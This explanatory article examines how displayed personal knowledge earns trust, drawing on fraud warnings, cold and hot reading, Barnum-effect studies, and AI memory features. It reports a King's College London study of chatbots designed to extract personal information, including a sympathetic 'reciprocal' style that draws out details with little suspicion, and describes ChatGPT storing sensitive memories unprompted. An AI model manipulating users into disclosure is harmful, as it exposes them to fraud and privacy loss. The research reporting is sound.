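# Trust earned by showing personal knowledge, and how AI could exploit it

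## What is trust earned by showing personal knowledge?

People tend to trust someone more readily once that person shows some knowledge of them. Psychologists and sociologists have studied parts of this effect for decades. It now concerns AI researchers too, because conversational AI systems can very easily gather personal details and mention them.

A man gets a call from a woman who says she works in his bank's fraud department. She mentions the £64 he paid to a garage on Tuesday. He did make that payment, so he stops wondering whether she really works for the bank. At a clinic, a nurse remembers from a year ago that a patient is frightened of needles, and suggests that she lie down for her blood test. The patient relaxes and lies down. The man and the patient have each taken one small fact as a reason to depend on a near-stranger. The patient is probably right to do so, but the man's caller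 may be a fraudster trying to steal his savings.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes this attitude from trustworthiness, which is a property of the other person, so someone can trust a crook or distrust an honest nurse. Trusting someone means counting on them to be both competent and willing, usually for a particular task. A patient can trust a nurse to draw blood without trusting her to handle a mortgage.

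The entry also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in someone who really is trustworthy. If the man on the phone has good evidence but is talking to a thief, his trust is justified but not well-grounded.

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is. For Annette Baier, the difference is that people we trust can betray us, while something we merely rely on, such as an alarm clock, can only disappoint us. Researchers who study AI advice use "reliance" more narrowly. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) defines it as following the AI's advice in a decision, which an experimenter can observe. A person may tell a researcher that they distrust a caller and still transfer the money, or give an assistant the highest rating for trust and then ignore its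 advice, so a study that measures only trust or only reliance doesn't establish the other.

### Displayed knowledge and silent tailoring

Personalisation includes both displayed knowledge and silent tailoring. Displayed knowledge is a personal detail that a speaker mentions openly, so the listener sees that the speaker knows it. Silent tailoring is using personal information to shape a message without revealing that it was used. The nurse displayed her knowledge. If she had said nothing and just had the couch ready, she would have tailored her care silently.

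Hawkins and colleagues, whose scheme Yazan and colleagues adopt, drew a similar line between signalling to people that a message is meant for them and matching its content to whatever drives their behaviour. (Confusingly, they keep the word "personalization" for the signalling alone.)

When a caller mentions a customer's payment, the customer can at least ask how she knows about it. If she uses that knowledge to tailor what she says without mentioning it, she may still influence him, but he won't notice anything to question.

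### Three conclusions people draw

When a speaker shows personal knowledge of someone, that person tends to conclude "this is who they say they are", "they care about me" or "they understand my situation", and often all three. If the speaker claims to be from a bank or a clinic, their identity determines whether that institution's good reputation applies to them. A speaker who cares is more likely to be willing to help, and one who understands the situation is more likely to be competent to.

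**"This is who they say they are."** *Streetwise* (Gambetta and Hamill, 2005) is a study of how taxi drivers in Belfast and New York decide which strangers to pick up. Gambetta and Hamill point out that people can't observe identity directly, so they infer it from signs such as a face, a voice or a signature. The book retells a story about the London merchant bank Hambros, in which a Norwegian ship owner telephones to say he needs £200,000 within half an hour, or a repaired ship will stay stuck in Amsterdam. The manager arranges the payment while the man is still on the line. A trainee who has watched this asks the manager how he can be sure the caller was the ship owner, since voices are easy to imitate. The manager had excellent grounds for trusting the ship owner, but the trainee was asking whether the sign of identity was genuine or mimicked. Gambetta and Hamill call this the secondary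 trust dilemma.

A private fact answers the trainee's question only if hardly anyone except the genuine party could supply it. In Britain, Bank of Scotland's *Scam calls* page warns that a caller who knows a customer's personal and banking details may still be a fraud, and Halifax's *Scam calls* page adds that fraudsters use stolen details to win trust. The charity Crimestoppers gives the same warning about a mother's maiden name in *Protecting yourself against financial fraud*. Bank of Scotland advises customers to ring back on a number they already trust. This is a better test because a thief can know a customer's details without controlling the bank's phone line.

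**"They care about me."** People know that they try harder to remember what matters to them, and they assume that others do the same. Ray, Gomillion and colleagues, in *On Being Forgotten*, built a model on this idea and tested it in four studies. In one, 56 students at a British university kept a two-week diary of every time someone forgot something about them. They recorded 461 incidents, nearly half of them about personal details such as a name or degree subject. The four studies supported the view that people take being remembered as a sign of how much they matter to the other person. The researchers thought the effect might depend on how close the two people already were, but found no evidence that it did. If that holds up, a stranger can send this signal about as well as a friend.

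In *Deliberate Memory Display Can Enhance Conveyed Value*, Pintea and Ray (2025) studied simulated job interviews (404 participants over three experiments) and a simulated ice-breaker between new acquaintances (156 participants). People who deliberately showed what they remembered conveyed that they valued the other person, and doing so made their other attempts to convey this more effective. Participants did this too little unless prompted. The British Psychological Society notes in its digest that the interactions were all simulated and the participants all students, so the size of the effect in ordinary life is uncertain.

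It is often fair to infer that someone who remembers personal details cares. Ray's project description, *The Psychology of Being Forgotten*, defends this inference because care and attention do improve memory. But the inference depends on the remembering having taken some attention. If the nurse read "afraid of needles" off a screen ten seconds earlier, her remark is weaker evidence of caring, though she did take some trouble by reading the notes. Ray and colleagues found that how people explain being forgotten affects how they react to it. By the same logic, remembering should count for less when a database explains it, but that is an extrapolation from their results.

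Someone can pay close attention to a person without wishing them well. A confidence trickster may study a victim more closely than any friend does, because the victim is important to him as a source of money.

Health research offers the clearest examples of people trusting someone who understands their situation. In the stroke programmes described in *Exemplary post-discharge stroke rehabilitation programs*, staff learned about patients' histories, families and worries, and patients felt valued and accepted. One patient in *Co-producing adult attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) care in South Africa* said the clinicians had understood the situation well, and added, "I didn't have any reason to doubt their diagnosis." The review *Relational Attributes Associated with Treatment Adherence* counts eleven studies in which patients who trusted their providers kept to treatment better.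 It lists making the effort to learn a patient's story as one way to build trust, although few of the studies examined what builds it.

This conclusion is sound when the detail is relevant to the decision and the speaker has the skill to use it. A doctor who knows that a patient works nights may well choose a better dosing schedule. The nurse's memory is good evidence that she will draw blood considerately, but almost no evidence about whether the patient needs the test. The caller's knowledge of a garage bill has no bearing on whether her advice to move money is good.

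### Why a private fact used to be good evidence

For most of the last century, an outsider who wanted to know a stranger's latest bank payment had to steal a letter or bribe a clerk, which was seldom worth the trouble for a single victim. Banks relied on the same difficulty when they verified customers by their personal details. As early as 1906, a Baltimore banker recommended asking customers for their mother's maiden name.

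Signalling theory explains why this worked. The economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed it separately in the 1970s, Spence to explain what employers can infer from a degree and Zahavi to explain displays such as the peacock's tail. Donath (2011) writes in *Signals, cues and meaning* that a signal is reliable if sending it benefits an honest sender but would leave a dishonest one worse off. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer, who cannot afford to offer a three-year guarantee if he knows that his cars are bad.

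Gambetta and Hamill state the theory as two conditions: the benefit of being believed must exceed the cost of giving the sign for a genuine person, and must be less than that cost for an impostor. The condition on impostors matters far more. A smile doesn't meet it, because robbers can smile too. A sign can be easy for a genuine person to give, as long as it is harder for an impostor. For example, a genuine bank employee can easily cite a customer's last payment because it is on her screen.

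When a signal becomes easy to fake, it also becomes less useful to honest senders. Donath's example is a harmless butterfly with the bright colours of a poisonous one. While there are few of these mimics, birds avoid both kinds. As the mimics multiply, birds learn that bright butterflies are often good to eat, and the colours stop protecting even the poisonous ones. A real fraud officer now has much the same problem, because impostors can also show personal knowledge.

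The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid providers to verify identity by what a person knows about themselves, though they still allow such questions as one part of fraud management. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that NIST withdrew security questions partly because the answers are often "private but not secret". These rules cover customers who identify themselves to an organisation, but the weakness is the same when an organisation identifies itself to a customer.

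AI makes personal knowledge even easier to fake. Ashraf (2026) argues in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* that generative AI lets fraudsters tailor a false story to each target on a scale that once required large teams. The paper is a practitioner's conceptual work and does not measure how much easier faking has become.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the cost of faking matters. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that 20% of callers who claim to be from the bank are genuine, and that a genuine caller knows the customer's last payment 90% of the time. Suppose also that only 2% of impostors know it. Then the chance that a caller who knows the payment is genuine is

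(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.02) = 0.18 ÷ 0.196 ≈ 92%.

Now let cheap look-up put the fact in the hands of 60% of impostors, and change nothing else.

| Out of 1,000 calls | 2% of impostors know the fact | 60% of impostors know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine callers who know it | 180 | 180 |
| Impostors who know it | 16 | 480 |
| Chance that a caller who knows it is genuine | about 92% | about 27% |

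The customer hears the same words in both columns and can't tell from them that the number of other people who could have said them has changed. The fact is still weak evidence that the caller is genuine, since it raises the probability from 20% to 27%. But once more than 22.5% of impostors know the fact, a caller who cites it is more likely to be a fraud than not.

The share of impostors among callers also matters. Gambetta and Hamill observe that the more villains there are, the more convincing a signal has to be. If only 2% of callers were genuine, a caller who knew the hard-to-get fact would still have at most about a 48% chance of being genuine.

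How sure someone should be before trusting depends on the stakes. In Gambetta and Hamill's illustrative figures, a driver gains 3 from a good passenger and loses 3 to a bad one, so he should stop whenever the passenger is more likely to be good than bad. The bank customer has much more to lose than to gain. Suppose that trusting the caller instead of ringing back saves him trouble worth £50, but trusting a thief costs him £5,000. He should then be about 99% sure before trusting the caller, so the 92% of the old days would not have been enough.

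Gambetta and Hamill predict that drivers will look for clusters of signs, because several signs are harder to fake than one. Clusters give less protection when all the signs come from the same source. A thief with a stolen bank statement can name every payment on it, so naming a fifth payment correctly adds very little evidence of identity beyond the first.

### Where apparent knowledge comes from

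When a speaker seems to know something about a listener, either the listener told them, they looked it up, they inferred it from something else, or they guessed. The nurse's remark could have come from any of these. The patient may have mentioned her fear last year, or the nurse may have read about it in a colleague's notes. The nurse may have seen her go pale at the sight of the tray, or might say the same thing to everyone, since many people dislike needles.

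The patient would hear much the same sentence each time, but it would support different conclusions. Remembering what she said a year ago is some evidence of care, and reading her face correctly is some evidence of skill. Looking up a fact is mainly evidence of access to the record, and a lucky guess is evidence of very little. AI systems can use all four methods, and a chatbot's memory feature stores what users told it in earlier conversations. Fortune-tellers used likely guesses and the client's own reactions (cold reading) or secret research beforehand (hot reading), without any such technology.

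## How do fortune-tellers and mediums seem to know strangers?

Fortune-tellers and mediums seem to know strangers because their clients rarely notice where a remark came from. A client can easily mistake a lucky guess, or something she said herself earlier, for special knowledge.

### A cold reading, step by step

The "cold" in cold reading was mediums' slang by 1924 for a walk-in customer they didn't know, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*. The classic account is Ray Hyman's *Cold Reading* (1977). Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had read palms for money as a teenager, and he set out thirteen rules for doing it well. An invented client named Ruth, who is about fifty and wears a wedding ring, shows how the main rules work.

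The palm reader begins modestly. "I don't always find the right words," she tells Ruth, "so if something sounds a bit off, think what it might mean in your own life." Hyman considers this the most important step. It gives the palm reader an excuse for her mistakes and makes it Ruth's job to find a meaning. Ruth will later remember the particular events she thought of and give the palm reader credit for them.

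The palm reader then says that time is short and asks whether to start with the heart line, the fate line or the health line. Ruth chooses health. Hyman recommends this question because the choice reveals what sort of problem the client has. Even without it, the palm reader would have had a good chance of guessing correctly, since most clients come about love, money or health.

Palm readers can seem to know a stranger by using a technique Hyman calls fishing. They phrase a guess as a question, wait for the reaction, and turn the guess into a statement if the reaction is good. For example, a palm reader asks Ruth, "It isn't your own health that's worrying you, is it?" If Ruth said it was, the palm reader could reply, "I thought so," and if Ruth said it wasn't, "No, I didn't think so." Ruth says it's her mum's. "Yes, I can see an older woman," says the palm reader, "and you're the one who lies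 awake." Lying awake is a new guess, but a safe one, because Ruth is worried enough about her mother's health to pay a stranger to discuss it.

The palm reader next guesses, wrongly, that Ruth has a brother who could do more. She sees Ruth frown and quickly changes the brother to "someone who ought to be here and isn't". Ruth says that her sister lives in Spain. "There's distance between you," the palm reader agrees, "and I don't only mean miles." They are no longer talking about a brother, and the palm reader now has a sister, a country and probably a family quarrel to work with.

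Ten minutes later the palm reader sums up, telling Ruth that she has been looking after her mother while her sister stays in Spain, and that she feels guilty for resenting it. Ruth is astonished, and tells her husband that evening that a palm reader knew about Mum and about Spain, though Ruth had supplied both facts herself. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for three-quarters of the time. The client insisted afterwards that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

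Good cold readers do work out some true things about their clients. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a client in the 1930s who wore a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The character reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her penniless, so she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He also guessed correctly that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying again so soon. He told her to go ahead, although nothing he had learned by looking at her showed whether the man would make a good husband.

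A medium in front of an audience has even better odds. James Underdown, who investigates such shows, imagines a studio audience of 200 seated in three sections and assumes each person knows 150 people. A medium who asks one section "Who's Margaret?" is checking the name against about 10,000 acquaintances.

Practitioners can fool themselves too. Hyman didn't believe in palmistry when he started, but he came to believe in it after a few years of satisfied clients. A professional mentalist (a stage performer who appears to read minds) then suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their palms indicated, and those readings were just as successful.

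### Why vague statements feel personal

Hyman's clients judged his readings by whether they felt right. People tend to accept a statement as true because they can connect it with their own lives, which is called subjective validation. But a statement that is true of a client can be equally true of nearly everyone else. Psychologists call such statements Barnum statements, after the showman P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody.

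The clinical psychologist Bertram Forer tried out such statements on 39 of his own students in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). They filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, which Forer presented as a personality test. A week later he gave each of them a typed sketch with their name on it. The sketches were all identical, and to keep the students from noticing, he had them sit two seats apart, supposedly because of a quiz. Each sketch consisted of the same thirteen statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book. One was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Another described the student as outgoing at times and reserved at others.

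The students rated how well the test revealed personality and how well the sketch described them, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Rating | Students who gave it to the test | Students who gave it to the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 16 |
| 4 | 25 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average rating | 4.31 | 4.26 |

On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true. The number they accepted was not significantly related to how highly they rated the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer worried most about this step from "some of this fits me" to "this method works", because he thought both clinical psychologists and charlatans relied on it.

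All but one of the 39 students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. A stranger who said this to each of them would have been right 97% of the time, so getting it right is almost no evidence of knowing the person.

Forer's experiment had no comparison group, so it couldn't show what made the sketch convincing. Later researchers varied one thing at a time, and *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews their results. People rate a sketch as more accurate when they believe it is personal. In C. R. Snyder's experiments, which Hyman describes, people typically gave a stock sketch between 3 and 4 out of 5 when they thought it was true of people in general, and about 4.5 when they thought it was written for them. Snyder also tried a fake horoscope, whose text didn't depend on people's birth dates. They rated it about 3.2 as a general description,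 3.76 if they had first supplied their year and month of birth, and higher still if they had also supplied the day. Most replications agree, though Dickson and Kelly note two that found no significant effect.

Nearly every study that compared flattering and unflattering sketches found that people accepted the flattering ones more readily. But when Hyman and his students tried different mixtures of statements, the most convincing sketch was about three-quarters desirable statements that sounded specific and one-quarter undesirable ones that sounded general. The undesirable statements seemed to make the rest believable.

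The evidence on authority is more mixed. Hyman gave two groups of students the same sketch, telling one that it came from an astrologer and the other that it came from a new "Harvard Basic Personality Profile". Both groups agreed equally with the individual statements, but the Harvard group rated the whole sketch significantly higher. The astrology group pointed out that the statements would fit anyone. The status of the person who delivers the sketch seems to matter less. In one study, sketches from inexperienced students scored 4.05 and sketches from a psychologist 4.38, and the researchers concluded that people accepted both about equally readily. Dickson and Kelly conclude that status matters mainly when the feedback is unfavourable. They also found no reliable difference between feedback from computers and feedback from people, but the computers in those studies printed out results and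 couldn't hold a conversation.

People who accept Barnum statements are not simply gullible, since many of the statements are true of them, as Dickson and Kelly point out. When R. L. Greene asked students whether a sketch described them as unique individuals, they said that it was accurate but would fit their classmates equally well. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students found Barnum feedback more accurate than genuine test results but less individual. Asking only "How accurate is this?" will therefore tend to favour the Barnum text.

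In another comparison, by Norman Sundberg in 1955, 44 students each received a fake sketch and a real one that experienced psychologists had written from the student's test results. When asked which described them better, 26 chose the fake. About 22 would have done so by chance, so the result gives no sign that the students could recognise the real sketch, though it doesn't show that people prefer fakes. Seventy years later, people seem no harder to fool, according to research by Corentin Gonthier and Noémylle Thomassin (2025) described in The Ghana Report's *Why You Might Not Want to Trust a Personality Test*.

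### Hot reading, and what one real fact does

The American televangelist Peter Popoff, a hot reader, used to announce details about members of his audience as if by miracle. Observers saw his wife mingling with the crowd before a show, and noticed that he wore what looked like a hearing aid. In 1986 the magician James Randi investigated with Alexander Jason, an electronics expert. Using a radio scanner, Jason heard Popoff's wife sending information to her husband's earpiece. She and her aides had taken the information from prayer cards that the audience had filled in. Jason then made a video that set the intercepted messages beside Popoff's pronouncements.

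In 2017 a group of sceptics led by Susan Gerbic tested a stage medium. They created false Facebook profiles, and Gerbic and a colleague attended his show under the false names. The medium's messages from their supposed dead relatives included details from the profiles. Gerbic and her colleague didn't know those details themselves, so he couldn't have got them by cold reading.

A hot reader doesn't need many facts. Hyman advises that once a client believes the reader knows one thing that the reader couldn't have found out normally, "the client will automatically assume you know all" and will start to confide in the reader. Dickson and Kelly list a similar suggestion, that one or two stunningly accurate statements may lead a person to accept everything else, as a question for future research.

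This would happen for a fairly sensible reason. Someone who knows one obscure fact about us usually knows others, because they are a colleague, a relative or our doctor. Suppose the palm reader had begun by telling Ruth her mother's first name. "Someone has let you down" would then have sounded like a remark about her sister, from a person who evidently had a way of knowing such things. Ruth would be relying on a rule that works well with people who know her but fails with a hot reader who has looked up one name and is guessing the rest.

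### Are chatbots mechanical mentalists?

In 1977, Hyman called the computer program ELIZA "a primitive cold reader". Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT had written the program, and its "Doctor" version imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords, turned the user's sentences into questions, and fell back on phrases such as "Please go on" when it found nothing it could use. Users became emotionally involved even after learning that it was a simple program, and many insisted that a sympathetic human must be typing the replies.

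In July 2023, a few months after chatbots built on large language models became popular, the software developer Baldur Bjarnason revived the comparison in an essay called "The LLMentalist Effect". He argued that people see intelligence in chatbots for much the same reasons they see powers in a psychic. Enthusiasts choose to use chatbots, as believers choose to visit psychics. Publicity leads them to expect intelligence, and talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses the mistakes, much as talk of murky spirits excuses a medium's. The model produces a statistically likely reply, and users read it as a specific response to them.

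Bjarnason also suggested that chatbots might have picked up the mentalist's style in training. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of different answers, and raters with little time or expertise may prefer whatever sounds right, so the training could reward Barnum statements and similar devices. He thought the developers had done this by accident and had fooled themselves, as Hyman had with palmistry. The following year, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay a fantastic analysis in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*

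A blog post, *A psychic’s con* (2025), replies that chatbot answers are often far too specific for this explanation. Its writer asked ChatGPT how to polish a blade of traditional Japanese steel, and it listed specific abrasives to try next. A human sword polisher agreed with the chatbot's explanation of why this steel needed different treatment, and the pattern in the metal later showed very clearly. The post also objects that Bjarnason mistakes the component that produces plausible text for the whole system.

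This is one hobbyist's experience, but it is the right kind of evidence, because whether steel takes a polish doesn't depend on how much its owner wants to believe the advice. Programs and proofs can also be tested without relying on the user's feelings, by running the program or checking the proof with a computer. Bjarnason's argument therefore fails as a general account of what chatbots can do. It is much stronger when the user's own feeling is the only check on the answer, as it often is when a chatbot describes the user's character.

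### When an AI describes a person

A chatbot's description of someone may seem accurate because it contains Barnum statements, which apply to almost anyone, because the person read too much into it, or because the model used real information about them. All three can be true of the same description.

Bjarnason got his idea from Terence Eden's *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* (2023), which examines a chatbot's description of a man with a public profile. The description starts with a reasonable summary of what he does online, followed by remarks that he sometimes makes unfair generalisations and could be more open-minded. Eden invites readers to imagine that those remarks are about them. The description resembles a hot reading because the real facts at the start make the later remarks sound like knowledge too.

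ChatGPT gave the programmer Simon Willison such a description, crediting him with a natural ability to create tools that were "technically robust and unexpectedly resourceful". Willison could check the model's stored memories of him, and the praise went well beyond them. They contained little more than the fact that he had built some open-source projects.

People can also read personal knowledge into a description that contains none. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people answer questionnaires and play an investment game that appeared to analyse their choices. They then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or personality psychology. The half who received positive predictions rated them as significantly more valid and more personalised than the other half rated their negative ones. People who believed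 the AI predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones, and a more analytical thinking style made no significant difference. The study resembles Forer's experiment with an AI label added, and favourable content had the same effect.

AI fortune-telling is popular in China, and its users do some of the cold reader's work themselves. For *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 regular users and studied 1,842 posts in online communities. Users often repeated a question with small changes until they got a reading that satisfied them, discarding the misses that a human palm reader would have to discard herself. People facing major decisions were more cautious and tended to treat the AI's reading as one input among several. In about a third of the social media posts analysed in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models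 in China* (2026), users expressed surprise that a prediction had matched reality, and many took the coincidence as confirmation.

Sometimes, though, a model has real information about the user. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026), Grant Blashki, a doctor in Melbourne, describes asking an assistant about a child's rash. The answer ended with a question about whether the child was a patient or one of his grandchildren. The assistant's memory feature had stored the fact that he has grandchildren. Models can also infer personal information. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring*, models estimated people's traits from their own words, and the estimates matched self-reports about as well as those from established methods, or better.

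A person who feels that an AI knows them may be right, but they can't tell from the feeling alone. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), participants gave personality results from a chat with an AI and from a standard questionnaire the same average accuracy rating, 4 out of 5. But a high rating is weak evidence of accuracy, since Forer's students gave 4.26 to lines from an astrology book.

Few experiments compare truly personal AI text with text that only seems personal, and their results are mixed. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 participants tried to tell their true profile from its opposite. Fourteen succeeded, which is not significantly better than guessing. A significant result would have required at least 17, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the profiles apart. *Personality as Relational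 Infrastructure* (2026) compared messages fitted to the recipient's personality with ordinary ones. Fitting a message made no detectable difference to how people rated it, but people who received a larger share of fitted messages rated their messages as less generic overall. People may therefore need repeated contact before they notice real tailoring. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), who used an assistant over a longer period, rated the versions that had personal information about them as substantially more personalised.

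A better test could borrow its design from *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), in which 20 people ranked AI responses to various scenarios. One response was based on a profile that a model had inferred from the person's own messages, another was based on the person's questionnaire answers, and a third was generic. Researchers could similarly ask people to rank descriptions of themselves, with a Barnum sketch as the generic version. They would also need to ask Greene's question, whether the description would fit other people equally well, because Barnum text does best when people rate only its accuracy.

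## How do AI systems learn personal things about people?

AI systems learn a great deal about people from what people tell them, just as the palm reader knew about Ruth's sister in Spain because Ruth had told her. They can also read notes saved from earlier conversations, look in a connected email account or search the web. Even when none of these sources contains a detail, a language model may be able to infer it from something the person has written.

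### What people tell chatbots

People confide in chatbots partly because a chat feels private. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes Lorrie Cranor, who directs a security and privacy institute at Carnegie Mellon University. She compares chatbots to strangers on a plane, because people tell such strangers things they would never tell anyone they expected to see again. She adds that the AI is definitely recording the conversation, while a stranger is very unlikely to be.

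A chatbot can also learn personal details by asking for them. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built chatbots to do this at King's College London and tested them on 502 people. They combined three openly available language models with four conversational styles, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the twelve resulting chatbots. Participants could talk about anything they liked. They were told only that the study was about their experience of the chatbot, and learned the study's full purpose afterwards. Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers.

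| Style | How the chatbot behaved | Personal details it drew out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted normally, with no instruction to ask for details | Very few |
| Direct | Openly asked for personal information at every turn | The most, level with user-benefit |
| User-benefit | Answered the user's question first, then asked | The most, level with direct |
| Reciprocal | Also sympathised, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality | Fewer than direct or user-benefit, but significantly more than ordinary |

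The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most personal information, but many people disliked them, and one participant felt interrogated. People rated these chatbots as riskier for privacy and more often admitted giving them false or incomplete details. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of false information, for example by comparing a chat with the participant's record at Prolific, the recruitment website. In 33 of these cases, the participant had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, compared with four for the reciprocal chatbots and three for the ordinary ones.

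The reciprocal chatbots aroused much less suspicion. Participants trusted them about as much as the ordinary ones, and one participant said it felt like chatting with a friend. King's College London calls this style the most effective in its press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025). This is true for someone who wants true answers from an unsuspecting person, such as a fraudster preparing a phishing message, but not for someone who just wants as many answers as possible. King's also says that malicious chatbots could get users to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information.

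Conversation seems to have led people to disclose more. When the researchers instead gave people a form and offered a more personalised chat in return for filling it in, only 24% disclosed anything, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot. Most of what people revealed was fairly harmless, such as their age, hobbies and country, and the researchers counted a hobby the same as a health condition. Participants also knew they were in a university study, which may have made them more trusting than they would be with an unknown chatbot. However, people disclosed significantly more to the largest of the three models than to the two smaller ones, and today's best models are far more capable than any of them.

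### How a remark becomes a memory

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A memory feature saves notes and adds them to the text the model reads in later conversations.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT, "Remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) explains how the original version of the feature handled such a remark. The model wrote a short note and sent it to a tool called "bio", which stored it. When the user opened a new chat, the software added the stored notes to the instructions that the model received before the user's first message. If the user then asked what to pack, the model could use the destination and month without the user repeating them.

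A note like this goes out of date. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore. OpenAI's remedy is a background process it calls dreaming, which compiles memories from past chats. The company introduced this in April 2025 and began rolling out a much more capable version in June 2026. The new version can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. It also picks up details that users mention in passing, without being asked to remember them.

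OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants help planning a few free days in Singapore. ChatGPT first lists what it has stored about the user, including an interest in wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning, and then suggests a bird park and a night safari. The list is displayed knowledge. If ChatGPT had suggested the same bird park without the list, it would have been silently tailoring its answer from the same memory.

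### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memory contained. The researchers recruited 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States, through Prolific. These users used their right under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to get copies of their chat histories, then donated them. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

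ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request behind only 84 entries. The true share may be somewhat lower than 96%, because a keyword search will miss some requests and the paper's example keywords are all English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

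About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. About 7% contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and ethnic origin. But because each user had many entries, ChatGPT had stored special-category data about 54% of the participants, and health information about 35%. OpenAI's policy, however, was not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. The 28% and 7% are rough estimates, because the researchers classified the entries with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100.

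GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and here it agreed with the human annotators 93% of the time. But the researchers defined this category very broadly. Their examples include a memory that the user has been lonely despite having friends and family, and another that the user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, including ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded emotions, or about 7% of all entries.

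The paper's summary states that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The measurement behind this figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. That is weak evidence of accuracy, since "the user is afraid of dogs" shares most of its words with "my sister is afraid of dogs". The researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each memory followed from the history, which is a better test:

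| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| The user stated it, or it paraphrases what they said | 77% |
| It follows logically from what they said | 14% |
| What they said supports it weakly | 5% |
| What they said does not support it | 4% |

Some of the unsupported memories may still be true, because ChatGPT could have taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. Some of the weakly supported memories are guesses. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. This is probably correct, but a stored guess looks just like something the user said.

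Dash and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they studied only one company's product. They also collected the histories before OpenAI's June 2026 change. ChatGPT now depends even less on requests to remember things, so the share of memories it creates unprompted is unlikely to have fallen much. The shares of sensitive and inaccurate memories could have risen or fallen.

The researchers also propose a warning tool called Attribution Shield. It predicts what a chatbot would store from a message, warns the user if that information would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested two versions on about 36 messages. Human annotators judged that at least 95% of the rewordings revealed less about the user, and that roughly nine in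 ten still got an equally useful answer.

This is promising, but the test was very small and assessed each message separately. A system that compiles memories from many chats might infer from a month of impersonal questions about quitting cannabis that the user wants to quit. Users would also lose some of the benefit of memory, since a chatbot that has no record of their wanting to quit can't ask them later how it is going.

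### What connected apps and the web supply

Connected apps can supply details that a user never typed into a chat. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that memory can draw on files and apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, Plus and Pro users have also been able to set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives since August 2026. Google lets users connect Google Photos, Google Workspace, YouTube and its search services to its assistant, Gemini. In June, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini Live, the voice version, could now also use past chats and some connected apps.

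An inbox also contains a lot about other people. If Ruth connected hers, an assistant could read her sister's emails about their mother's health, though neither of them had agreed. Zhan and colleagues also saw participants tell chatbots personal things about friends and relatives.

If an AI system has a person's name, it can search the web for more public information about them, such as their employer or an old forum post. It can also use what it remembers about a user to word a search. For instance, ChatGPT may use a user's location or diet when it searches for restaurants.

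### What a model can infer from writing

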